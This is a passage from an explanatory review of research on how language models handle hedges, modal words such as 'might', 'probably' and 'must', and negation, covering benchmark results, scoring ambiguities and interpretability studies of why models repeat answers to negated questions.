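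This helps explain why the changes build up in one direction. Sentences that became more certain than the original rarely went back, while those that became less certain were more likely to switch. The radiology texts also had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 epistemic markers per 100 words versus 1.54 in the scientific texts.

### Is shorter text the cause?

A model may remove hedges simply to shorten a text, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But news rewriting still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did after the researchers adjusted for length, similarity in meaning and which model wrote the text.

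In the news task, several models still raised the certainty of about 45% to 55% of sentences when the rewrite was within one word of the original length. Shortening therefore can't be the whole cause. These rewrites can still lose hedges, because a model can delete "may" and use the space for something else. A model can also choose a stronger verb. For example, several models changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Researchers have discovered that" or a similar phrase.

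Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and invent nothing lowered the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. In the scientific paraphrases, the models then raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which nearly eliminated the overall bias, but two in five sentences still differed from the original in how certain they sounded.

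## Do models draw the right inferences from "might", "probably" and "must"?

The strongest models usually answer correctly when asked in plain words whether one hedged statement follows from another. Their scores fall sharply when the question contains a negation, but much of that drop probably comes from ambiguous questions rather than faulty reasoning. Small models do much worse, and many give the same answer to almost every question.

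### Which inferences are valid

An inference is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. "The patient must be stable" supports "The patient is probably stable", which supports "The patient might be stable". If each word requires a minimum probability, as Lassiter proposed, any probability high enough for "must" is high enough for the other two.

"Might" doesn't imply "probably", and "probably" doesn't imply "must". A patient with a 10% chance of being stable might be stable but probably isn't. A patient with a 60% chance is probably stable, but a doctor can't say that the patient must be stable.

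Statements with "probably" also don't combine the way plain statements do. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of being stable. If their conditions are unrelated, the chance that both are stable is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it is improbable that both are, even though each one probably is. If their conditions are related, the chance can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. But if it is probable that both patients are stable, it follows that each one probably is.

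A conclusion that doesn't follow may still be true. From "The patient might be stable" alone, a reader can't tell whether the patient is probably stable. The reader should therefore answer "no" to "Does it follow that the patient is probably stable?" and "I can't tell" to "Is it false that the patient is probably stable?"

### Early tests with "might" and "must"

In 2024, Holliday and colleagues gave 29 models short inferences with "if", "might" and "must". For each inference pattern, they wrote 20 everyday problems and 20 more with made-up words, so that a model couldn't rely on its knowledge of the world. On the patterns that logicians agree are valid or invalid, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest, at 89.5%, while several small models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o from 80% to 89% and Mistral 7B from 49% to 70%.

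Some mistakes were common even among the best models. Almost all of them accepted the inference from "might be A and might be B" to "might be both A and B". For example, a set of keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, but it can't be in both places.

The GPT-4 models also gave answers that contradicted one another. Two of the problems began "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden." The models concluded that Fido is inside when the next premise was that it is not the case that Fido must be in the garden, but not when it was that Fido might not be in the garden. They also accepted that "might not" implies "not must", so any conclusion that follows from the "not must" version also follows from the "might not" version.

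Refusing was the better answer in both cases. If nobody knows where Fido is, it isn't true that he must be in the garden, but he could still be there. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models applied a familiar pattern, "A or B, not B, therefore A", too widely. The pattern is valid for plain statements, and the "not must" version looks like an example of it, while the "might not" version doesn't. The contradiction remained when the models reasoned step by step. When leading models answered all the questions in one conversation, their consistency depended heavily on the order of the questions.

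Holliday and colleagues compared the models with what philosophers and linguists report about human reasoning, and didn't test any people themselves.

Models did better on simpler steps. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 480 one-step problems, such as going from "certain" to "possible" or the other way round. GPT-4o got 94% right when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five, got 76% right when it answered directly.

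### A test built around "probably"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) extended this kind of test to "probably" in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They generated 14,320 prompts from 15 templates and gave them to 29 models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.7 to a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. The templates covered ten valid patterns and three invalid ones. In one of the invalid patterns, the models read that Savir might be at the party and had to say whether it was true that he would probably be there.

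The researchers asked about each inference in five ways, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Does it follow that...?", and wrote a negated version of each. They also varied the names and activities, which usually changed a model's accuracy by only a few points. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" straight away, and the researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off or to its lowest setting wherever possible.

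The table gives the average accuracy of all 29 models on seven of the patterns, including affirmative and negated questions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Inference | Valid? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "probably" to "might" | yes | 74.3% |
| "probably A and B" to "probably A" | yes | 69.5% |
| "if A then B" and "probably A" to "probably B" | yes | 69.5% |
| "must" to "probably" | yes | 63.3% |
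| "probably" to "certain" | no | 68.3% |
| "might" to "probably" | no | 44.7% |
| "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B" | no | 42.8% |

The score for "must" may be too low because the example sentence is ambiguous. "Savir must be at the party" can also mean that Savir has a duty to go, which doesn't make it probable that Savir will be there.

### Answer bias and the competence floor

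A model can score respectably on yes-or-no questions without following the logic. Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest models, got 54.8% right overall by answering "yes" most of the time. On affirmative questions, it accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3.0% of the invalid ones.

To expose this, Hasan and colleagues divided the questions into four groups. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7, with the answer they counted as correct in brackets.

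| | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | 89.2% (yes) | 76.2% (no) |
| Invalid inference | 87.0% (no) | 24.8% (yes) |

They then averaged the two groups in which "yes" is correct and the two in which "no" is correct:

Accuracy when the answer is "yes" = (0.892 + 0.248) / 2 = 0.570

Accuracy when the answer is "no" = (0.762 + 0.870) / 2 = 0.816

The answer bias is the "yes" figure minus the "no" figure. For Opus it is −0.246, so the model leans towards "no". The competence floor is the lower of the two figures, which for Opus is 0.570. The floor is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, about 0.5 for one that guesses at random, and 1 for a perfect one.

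Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. Some of the valid patterns depend on assumptions that a careful reasoner could dispute, so Hasan and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the least controversial patterns. Ten models then exceeded 0.5.

They conclude that most models answer from a fixed bias rather than by judging the inference. This is convincing for the small models. On affirmative questions alone, only one of the 15 models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer got more than half of the valid inferences and more than half of the invalid ones right, compared with nine of the 14 larger models.

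It is much less convincing for the best models. Counting only affirmative questions raises the floor to 0.870 for Opus and 0.977 for Gemma 4 31B. The floor stays at about 0.65 for Sonnet because Sonnet accepted too many invalid inferences even on affirmative questions. Negated questions therefore account for most of the shortfall in Opus and Gemma, but not in Sonnet.

### Why "not correct" is harder than "incorrect"

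Hasan and colleagues compared questions negated with a single word ("incorrect" or "invalid") and with "not" ("not correct" or "not valid"). The models averaged 52.3% accuracy with the single words and 33.6% with "not". Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 17.5% means Sonnet consistently gave the answer Hasan and colleagues counted as wrong. In ordinary English, someone who asks "Is it not correct that Paris is the capital of France?" expects agreement, and "yes" means that Paris is the capital. The researchers mention this ambiguity, but their scoring treats "yes" as "yes, it is not correct".

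Languages differ in what "yes" means as an answer to a negative question. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) describes systems in which "yes" affirms the word that the question names, and others in which it confirms the negative statement. Linguists usually put English in the first group and Japanese in the second, although speakers of the same language vary. The models' answers to questions with a negated evaluative adjective followed the first system 97% of the time in English but only 21% in Chinese. A "yes" in English therefore doesn't show that a model has misunderstood the inference.

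Scoring the same answers the other way round gives an estimate of the ambiguity's effect. The last column below counts "yes" as agreement that the inference holds. These six models almost always answered "yes" or "no", so each figure in that column is 100% minus the figure in the column before it.

| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" | The same "not" answers, with "yes" as agreement |
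|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

For five of the six models, the gap disappears or reverses. These models seem to have judged the inferences about as well as before and used "yes" as an English speaker often would. Gemma 4 31B is the exception, since neither reading gives it a score close to its 91.5%. It may have switched between the two readings.

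The floor leaves out the "not correct" and "not valid" questions but includes "Does it not follow that...?", which has the same ambiguity. The models averaged 29.2% on that form and between 49% and 58% on the other four negated forms. Opus, Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B each scored at least 60 points lower on it than on the others. This form therefore lowers the best models' floor for a reason that has little to do with "probably" or "might".

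### When a conclusion is neither true nor false

The strongest models did worst on negated questions about invalid inferences. All nine models with a floor above 0.5 scored below 50% on them. These low scores are again partly due to how the answers were scored.

Suppose a model is told only that Savir might be at the party and is asked whether it is false that Savir will probably be there. Hasan and colleagues count "yes" as correct because the inference from "might" to "probably" is invalid. But the premise doesn't show that the conclusion is false. An answer of "no" may mean only that nothing rules the conclusion out, and the model had no option to answer "can't tell".

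The question "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" avoids the problem because it is about the inference rather than the conclusion. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rounds to 100% on the "valid" and "invalid" questions combined, compared with 85% for "true" and "false" and 87% for "correct" and "incorrect". Sonnet, Opus and Gemma 4 12B also did best with "valid" and "invalid", though by smaller margins. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 63% of those questions right, compared with 85% for "true" and "false".

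The floor of 0.570 reflects both Opus's grasp of these words and its handling of awkward questions, some of which have no clearly correct answer. It therefore doesn't mean that Opus is little better than chance at reasoning with "probably".

### Combining two probable statements

Hasan and colleagues tested the inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B" in two versions. One involved two people who would each probably be at the same activity, and the other involved one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. On affirmative questions, Sonnet rejected the inference 96.5% of the time with two people but only 56.5% of the time with one. Qwen3 14B went from 100% to 4%. Opus and Gemma 4 31B rejected it at least 99% of the time in both versions.

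The researchers treat such changes as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, because both versions have the same logical form. But if Savir has to attend the event to give the presentation, a 60% chance that Savir will give it is also a 60% chance that Savir will do both. The conclusion is then true, although the argument's form doesn't guarantee it. Models that accepted it may have been using what they know about presentations. A version with two unrelated activities would show whether they were.

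### How people do on similar problems

Hasan and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether models are worse than people at these inferences. The closest comparison is in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025), which collected 710 answers to short logic problems from adults fluent in English. In one problem, either Jane was watching a show or John was reading, and Jane wasn't watching. Participants had to say whether they could infer that John was reading. Some versions described what was certain or possible instead of what was true.

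People got 59.5% right. They scored 90.1% on the most familiar valid pattern, "if A then B, A, therefore B". But they often accepted invalid inferences, and on one kind of "if" problem they correctly rejected the conclusion only 22.5% of the time.

If each argument form counts equally, people were right about 73% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 46% when it was "no". Their competence floor would therefore be about 0.46, below the 0.5 that most of the 29 models failed to reach, so a floor below 0.5 isn't evidence of a failing peculiar to models. But people and models were given different problems, so a model with a higher floor doesn't necessarily reason better than people about "probably".

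OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason step by step before answering, solved 92.6% of a sample of the same problems, and its floor would be about 0.89. It solved every problem about possibility but only 77.3% of those about certainty. The open models that Wang and Shi tested tended to answer "no" to questions about certainty, and the researchers found no similar tendency in people.

### What changes when models reason first

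Hasan and colleagues leave longer answers to future work, so the evidence on the effect of reasoning comes from other tests. Reasoning made a very large difference in one of them, from Andrieu and Sileo's *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026). They wrote pairs of problems about what is necessary and possible. The problems in each pair had the same premises and conclusion but stated different rules about how possibilities relate to one another. The conclusion followed under only one of the rules, and a model had to get both problems right.

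A model that looked only at the rule could score 50% on these pairs. When answering directly, four of five recent models scored between 2.5% and 25%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65%. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4% to 88.1% when the researchers turned on its reasoning and kept the prompts the same. The pairs are formal puzzles rather than everyday sentences, and the researchers didn't test people on them. Even so, the jump shows that direct answers can badly underestimate what a model can do with "necessary" and "possible".

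The results are more mixed for everyday sentences. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared four open reasoning models with three open models that don't reason by default. They used 20 problems for each pattern and asked the models whether one statement "follows from" another. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the researchers expected people to give in everyday reasoning.

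| Inference | Expected answer | Reasoning models | Other models, step by step | Other models, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "must be A or B" to "must be A" | reject | 100% | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| "might be A or B" to "might be A" | accept | 58.8% | 96.7% | 100% |
| "might be A" to "might not be A" | accept | 2.5% | 41.7% | 61.7% |

The reasoning models never made the mistake in the top row. In the other two rows, standard logic and ordinary use differ. In standard logic, "might" doesn't imply "might not", but people usually infer it, because a speaker who was certain would normally have said so.

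Whether a model is wrong to reject the inference depends on the question. If the question is whether a statement strictly follows, "no" is a reasonable answer. But if a doctor writes that a patient "might have pneumonia or bronchitis", an assistant that doesn't list pneumonia as a possibility has misread the note.

The models could partly switch between formal logic and everyday reasoning. Ozeki and colleagues tested them on six patterns in which the two disagree, some of them about permission and duty. Telling the models to answer as people naturally would raised the share of everyday answers from 9% to 49% for gpt-oss-120b and from 28% to 76% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. When told to use strict formal logic, both models gave the logical answer at least 97% of the time. The researchers took the "everyday" answers from the literature on logic and language and didn't check them with participants,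 so it is unclear how closely people would match them.

### Choosing the word that fits the evidence

Models also have to choose these words themselves. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this in eight open models with 150 short stories. In one type of story, somebody hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "might" be in either of the others. The models had to pick the right kind of modal verb in both versions.

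| Model | Accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

Qwen2 7B picked the same kind of verb for both versions of nearly every story, so its score of 51.2% shows almost no sensitivity to the evidence. Li and colleagues didn't test people, but they cite a similar experiment with hidden objects in which adults scored between 97% and 100%, close to the best model's score.

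The models were more accurate when the evidence called for "must" than when it called for "might". This is more worrying than the reverse, because writing "must" when two boxes are left claims something the evidence doesn't support, much as a rewrite does when it changes "may be present" to "are present". If a model writes "might" when only one box is left, it understates the evidence, but the statement is still true.

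Li and colleagues also tested whether the models could choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". They used 30 stories in which one character moves an object without another knowing, and wrote eight statements about each story, some about where the object was and some about what the characters thought. The larger models chose the expected verb for 61% to 73% of the statements, and none got all eight right in more than 5.6% of cases. They did much better on facts than on beliefs. Some of the expected answers may depend on convention, since a reader who has followed the whole story could reasonably claim to know what a character believes. Without answers from people, it is hard to tell how many of the errors came from misjudging the evidence.

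## Why do models often repeat an answer when the question is negated?

A model that correctly answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" often gives the same answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" In tests published in October 2026, eight models did this in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Experiments on the inner workings of smaller models suggest that "not" usually weakens a model's preference for the original answer, but often too little to change the answer it gives. However, the questions are very odd, and the researchers didn't find out how people would answer them.

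### Early tests with blanks to fill

BERT learns by filling in missing words, so in early tests of negation, researchers gave it sentences with a blank. Allyson Ettinger took such sentences from psychology experiments for *What BERT is not* (2019) and found "clear failures with the meaning of negation", though the test sets were small.

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested pretrained language models on 42,867 negated sentences. The larger version of BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and about 74% after "Birds cannot". In the two largest groups of facts in the test, its most likely word stayed the same when the sentence was negated 45% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Its answers made more sense after "The capital of X is not", where its most likely words included "listed" and "known"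 instead of the name of a city. Kassner and Schütze point out that people write sentences like "The capital of X is not known" more often than ones like "The capital of X is not Paris".

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected in *Context Matters* that the prompt "Birds cannot" is a poor test of negation. Someone might say "Birds cannot fly" about a group of ostriches, or put it in a quiz as a false statement. Hardly anyone has a reason to say that birds cannot breastfeed, although it is true. A model that predicts text could therefore complete the prompt with "fly" even if it handles negation well.

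Their own test included the missing context. In one passage, Jessica, who works as a printer, doesn't like to draw but does like to do something else, which the model has to fill in. They chose the denied hobby from the model's predictions of what Jessica likes, which made repetition more likely. The best model, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated the denied hobby in about 8% of cases. When the passage instead described the person as doing the activity often, the model repeated it in about 52% of cases.

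The models clearly responded to "not", but they were more likely to repeat a denied hobby if it had been their top guess before the denial. The best model repeated a denied top guess almost 14% of the time, compared with less than 3% for hobbies much further down its list. For a version of BERT, the figures were almost 40% and about 2%.

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that larger models did worse on sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". They measured what share of the probability of a model's top guesses went to a list of wrong answers. The share was 8.3% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 17.2% for GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and 19.5% for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In tests on smaller models, errors became much more common when the plain sentence came just before the negated one, because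 the models tended to repeat the word they had just read.

Training on instructions did help when the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of such questions with negation, InstructGPT got 64.0% right and GPT-3 got 26.7%. Guessing would get about a third right. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on four of the five sets. The exception tested inferences like "does not own a dog" to "does not own a mammal", which is invalid because the person may own a cat. ChatGPT did well in a small trial, so Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

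### Eight recent models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used mostly complete questions, which leave a model less to guess about the context. They took the questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, reasoning and pictures, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They then used GPT-5.6 Luna to filter out faulty questions, which left 105,048 examples, and kept about half of these for testing.

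Each model answered the plain question and the negated one separately. The researchers looked only at cases where the plain answer was right and checked whether negating the question changed the answer. If it did, they checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about a capital.

| Model | Plain answer right | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
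|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52.0% of its correct answers when the question was negated, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 39.7%. Within the Gemma family, larger models did better, the reverse of what Truong and colleagues found on fill-in-the-blank tests. The type of question also made a large difference. Sonnet changed its answer on 73.7% of one set of picture questions, but on only 34.9% of a set of reasoning questions about invented people.

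The six open models repeated their original answer to a negated question more often when they had given that answer a higher output probability, although the strength of this link varied. One might expect the opposite, since a model that assigns a higher probability to Madrid as the capital of Spain should be better able to exclude Madrid when the question is negated.

Models also tended to give the same answer to similar negated questions. If a model's usual answer to "What is not the capital of...?" is "Paris", it gets Spain right and France wrong. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when its usual answer differed from the original answer, but only 34.2% of the time when they matched. The difference went in the same direction in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

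### How odd the questions are

Almost any city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so people have little reason to ask it. Someone who was asked might suspect a typo and answer "Madrid", or ask what the other person wanted to know. Other questions in the test are even stranger, such as "Who is never the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?"

The quality checks didn't address this problem. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check whether each question was grammatical and clear, and whether the negation applied to the whole claim, but told it to ignore how natural the question sounded. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 questions by the same criteria. The team did not collect people's answers, so the results can't show that models repeat an answer after negation more often than people would.

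They also don't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering. Reasoning could make a large difference, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Flash on puzzles about what is necessary and possible. The repetition rates may be weak evidence of how often these two models would make the mistake when they reason first.

Still, "Madrid" is a wrong answer to the question as written. Models treating "not" as a typo can't fully explain the repetition, because then it wouldn't matter whether the original answer was also the model's usual answer to negated questions. It does matter, which suggests that models sometimes respond to "not" by choosing a stock alternative without checking that it differs from the answer they need to avoid.

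### How "not" changes the answer

Yoon and colleagues examined cases in which a model had changed its answer to a suitable alternative, to see how negation works when it succeeds. They did most of this work on Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. Their main method was activation patching, which copies some of the internal numbers from the model's run on one question into its run on another. If copying numbers from the plain question into the run on the negated question moves the model back towards "Madrid", the numbers they replace carry part of the effect of "not".

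They measured the model's preference as the gap g between the log-probability of the new answer and that of the original answer. The size of an effect is then

shift = (g_negated − g_patched) / (g_negated − g_plain)

Suppose g is −4 on the plain question, where the model favours "Madrid", and 2 on the negated one, where it favours "Paris". If patching lowers g on the negated question from 2 to 0.5, it removes 1.5 of the 6-point difference, a shift of 25%. A shift of 100% would return g to −4, undoing the whole effect of the negation.

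Information about "not" mostly reaches the last token of the prompt indirectly. In layers 8 to 11, it passes to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, it moves from these and other words to the last token, where the model computes its answer. Patching these later paths produced shifts of up to 21.9%, compared with 1.3% for the direct path from "not" to the last token.

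By then, "not" changes the numbers at the last token in much the same way whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues averaged this change over many questions and called the result the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the last token's numbers, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

Such a signal may matter less in other models. At the layers the researchers chose for detailed tests, removing it raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share stayed at about 20%. So the evidence that one shared signal controls negation is strong only for the two Gemma models.

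After the signal arrives in Gemma 3 12B, some attention heads (the units that bring in information from other tokens) take less from "Spain", which the model needs to retrieve "Madrid". Other heads keep the answer within the right category by making cities in general more likely. Neurons in the feed-forward layers then favour particular alternatives, such as "Paris", over "Madrid".

The researchers tested these parts by resetting them to the values they had on the plain question. Resetting five heads produced a shift of 21.4%, resetting 256 neurons produced a shift of 24.7%, and resetting both produced a shift of 35.2%. Resetting randomly chosen heads and neurons in the same layers produced shifts of about 2% or less, so the identified parts do help to produce the new answer. But most of the effect of negation remained, so other parts of the network contribute too.

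The neurons change the model's preferences in a similar way for all questions of one kind, whatever the original answer was. That would explain why the model favours certain answers. It moves towards "Paris" when the question is about a capital, and doesn't reliably adjust when the negation rules out "Paris".

### Why the change is often too small

When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the same changes were weaker. In one head, the share of attention on tokens such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it didn't.

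Strengthening the changes corrected fewer than half of the errors. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases in which the model had repeated its answer and removed everything that five heads took from tokens such as "Spain". The model still repeated its answer in 94.9% of them. Doubling the changes in the neurons lowered this to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. Weak suppression in those heads therefore accounts for few of the failures, and the neurons matter more.

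The reason for the link with confidence is also unclear. If a model repeats its surest answers because these heads retrieve them more strongly, the heads should support the original answer more strongly in the failures than in the successes. The researchers tested four models and found no such difference. In Gemma 3 4B, the support was weaker in the failures.

### Training with a larger push

Even without a full explanation, Yoon and colleagues could use the link with confidence to design a training method. Negation already changes the scores a model gives to possible answers, and the method exaggerates that change:

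target score = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

A β of 1 leaves the scores on the negated question unchanged. The method searches for the smallest β at which some other answer outscores the original answer by as much as the original outscored the runner-up on the plain question. The required lead is therefore larger when the model was more confident in its original answer.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and negation changes the scores to 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". With a β of 2.67, "Madrid" drops to 4.67 and "Paris" rises to 8.67, which gives "Paris" the required lead of 4. The researchers then train the model to match the new scores, while penalising any change in its responses to plain questions.

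They trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the six benchmarks and compared the method with three standard methods. The table shows results on the other five benchmarks. Variety is 100% minus the most common answer's share of all answers.

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Confidence-based method | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
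| Copying other answers of the same kind | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalising the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Rewarding a preference for another answer | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The last two methods taught the model to avoid the original answer, but its new answers were often the wrong kind of thing. Copying other answers made it rely on a few stock replies. The new method largely avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

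The 85% is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. The researchers reported that the trained model changed its answer in 40.2% of cases when the original answer was also the model's favourite, and in 67.1% when it wasn't. An average over the two groups should lie between those figures. The test also used the same four ways of negating a question as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at reading negation in ordinary text.

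### When late layers override "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues argue instead that models process negation correctly in their middle layers but make errors because later layers override the result.

They tested six base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, with about 7 billion parameters each. The 648 pairs of prompts included "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "indeed" in place of "not". For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for two answers, such as "dog" and "frog". This is a more natural test than asking what isn't the capital of Spain, since people sometimes ask for an animal that isn't an amphibian.

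| Model | Right with "indeed" | Right with "not" | "Not" moved the scores the right way | Right with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |

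The models chose the right answer to only about half of the negated prompts, which is about what random guessing would give. But "not" almost always made the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. If "frog" is 20 times as likely as "dog" after "indeed" and only twice as likely after "not", the model has responded to the negation, but a test that records only the final answer would just show that it got the answer wrong.

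To find out why the models did poorly on negated prompts, the researchers switched off attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, each token could attend only to itself and the first token in the prompt, which carries no useful information. Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 points on the negated prompts and stayed nearly the same on the plain ones. The best starting layer was in the second half of the network in every model.

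Zhou and colleagues conclude that late attention heads follow a shortcut, promoting "frog" because it is strongly associated with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". Accuracy improved when the researchers switched these heads off, which is good evidence that the heads cause some of the errors. But the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts they report results on, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts. About a third of the answers remained wrong, so the shortcut can't be the only cause.

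The shortcut seems to form early in training. In copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages, accuracy on the negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. Even in the early copies, "not" generally moved the scores in the right direction.

### Suppressing an answer or constructing another

A model could process "an animal that is not an amphibian" in two ways. In suppressive processing, it retrieves animals in general and then lowers the scores of the amphibians. In constructive processing, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian", perhaps something close to "mammal", and uses that to raise the scores of suitable answers.

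Zhou and colleagues found signs that Llama 3.1 8B both promotes words that fit a negated phrase and suppresses words related to the denied idea. They looked at which words the middle attention layers made more or less likely. For a prompt about things that aren't gases, these layers promoted "solid", and for one about places not in Europe, they suppressed "European". The researchers then used another language model to search the affected words for related ones. This search found promoted words that fitted the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the denied idea in more than 30%.

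The researchers infer that construction plays the larger part, but the counts may exaggerate the difference. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a related word is easier to find among the promoted ones. An example also counted if a single related word appeared in any layer they examined.

The two papers agree that information about "not" moves to the words it modifies and then, in the middle layers, to the end of the prompt. They disagree about what goes wrong afterwards. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model computes a suitable meaning for the negated phrase, but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues attribute the error to the correction for negation itself, which is too weak or happens to favour the original answer.

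Some of this disagreement may come from the prompts. "Not an amphibian" describes a group of animals that a model can represent directly, whereas "not the capital of Spain" narrows the answer very little, and the prompt doesn't include the city to avoid. The accounts of failure may also overlap. The attention heads that keep retrieving "Madrid" in Gemma 3 12B are in the second half of the network, so they could be examples of the shortcut that Zhou and colleagues describe. Switching off late attention while a model answers Yoon and colleagues' questions would help settle whether the accounts overlap.

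Yoon and colleagues also say their mechanism differs from how people process negation, since on some accounts people keep the original idea in mind and use it to decide what to exclude. That contrast is too simple, because people also seem to replace "not tidy" with "messy", which resembles constructive processing.

### Finding "not" and finding what it applies to

Parts of a network that handle negation in one kind of sentence may behave differently in another. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, traced much of the effect of negation in the smallest GPT-2 model to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching these heads off made the model less sensitive to negation, by the researchers' score, on their own sentences, but slightly more sensitive on an outside test set.

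The study's score is also questionable because it treats a word becoming less likely after a negation as a failure. "France" should become less likely when "Paris is the capital of" changes to "Paris is not the capital of". The study therefore supports the idea that the middle layers matter, but it is weak evidence about whether these heads help or hinder.

A model also has to work out which part of a sentence "not" applies to. In "The patient does not have a fever but is coughing", it applies to the fever but not to the cough. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two small models ten solved examples, then had them pick out either the negation word in a new sentence or the part of the sentence it covers.

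Qwen3 4B identified the negation word 64.3% of the time. It identified the words covered by the negation 76.0% of the time when it had to copy them out, but only 32.6% of the time when it had to give just the last one. When it had to mark every word with a 0 or a 1, it never got a sentence completely right. If a model reliably tracked what "not" covers, its accuracy shouldn't depend so much on the answer format, although marking every word also requires careful counting.

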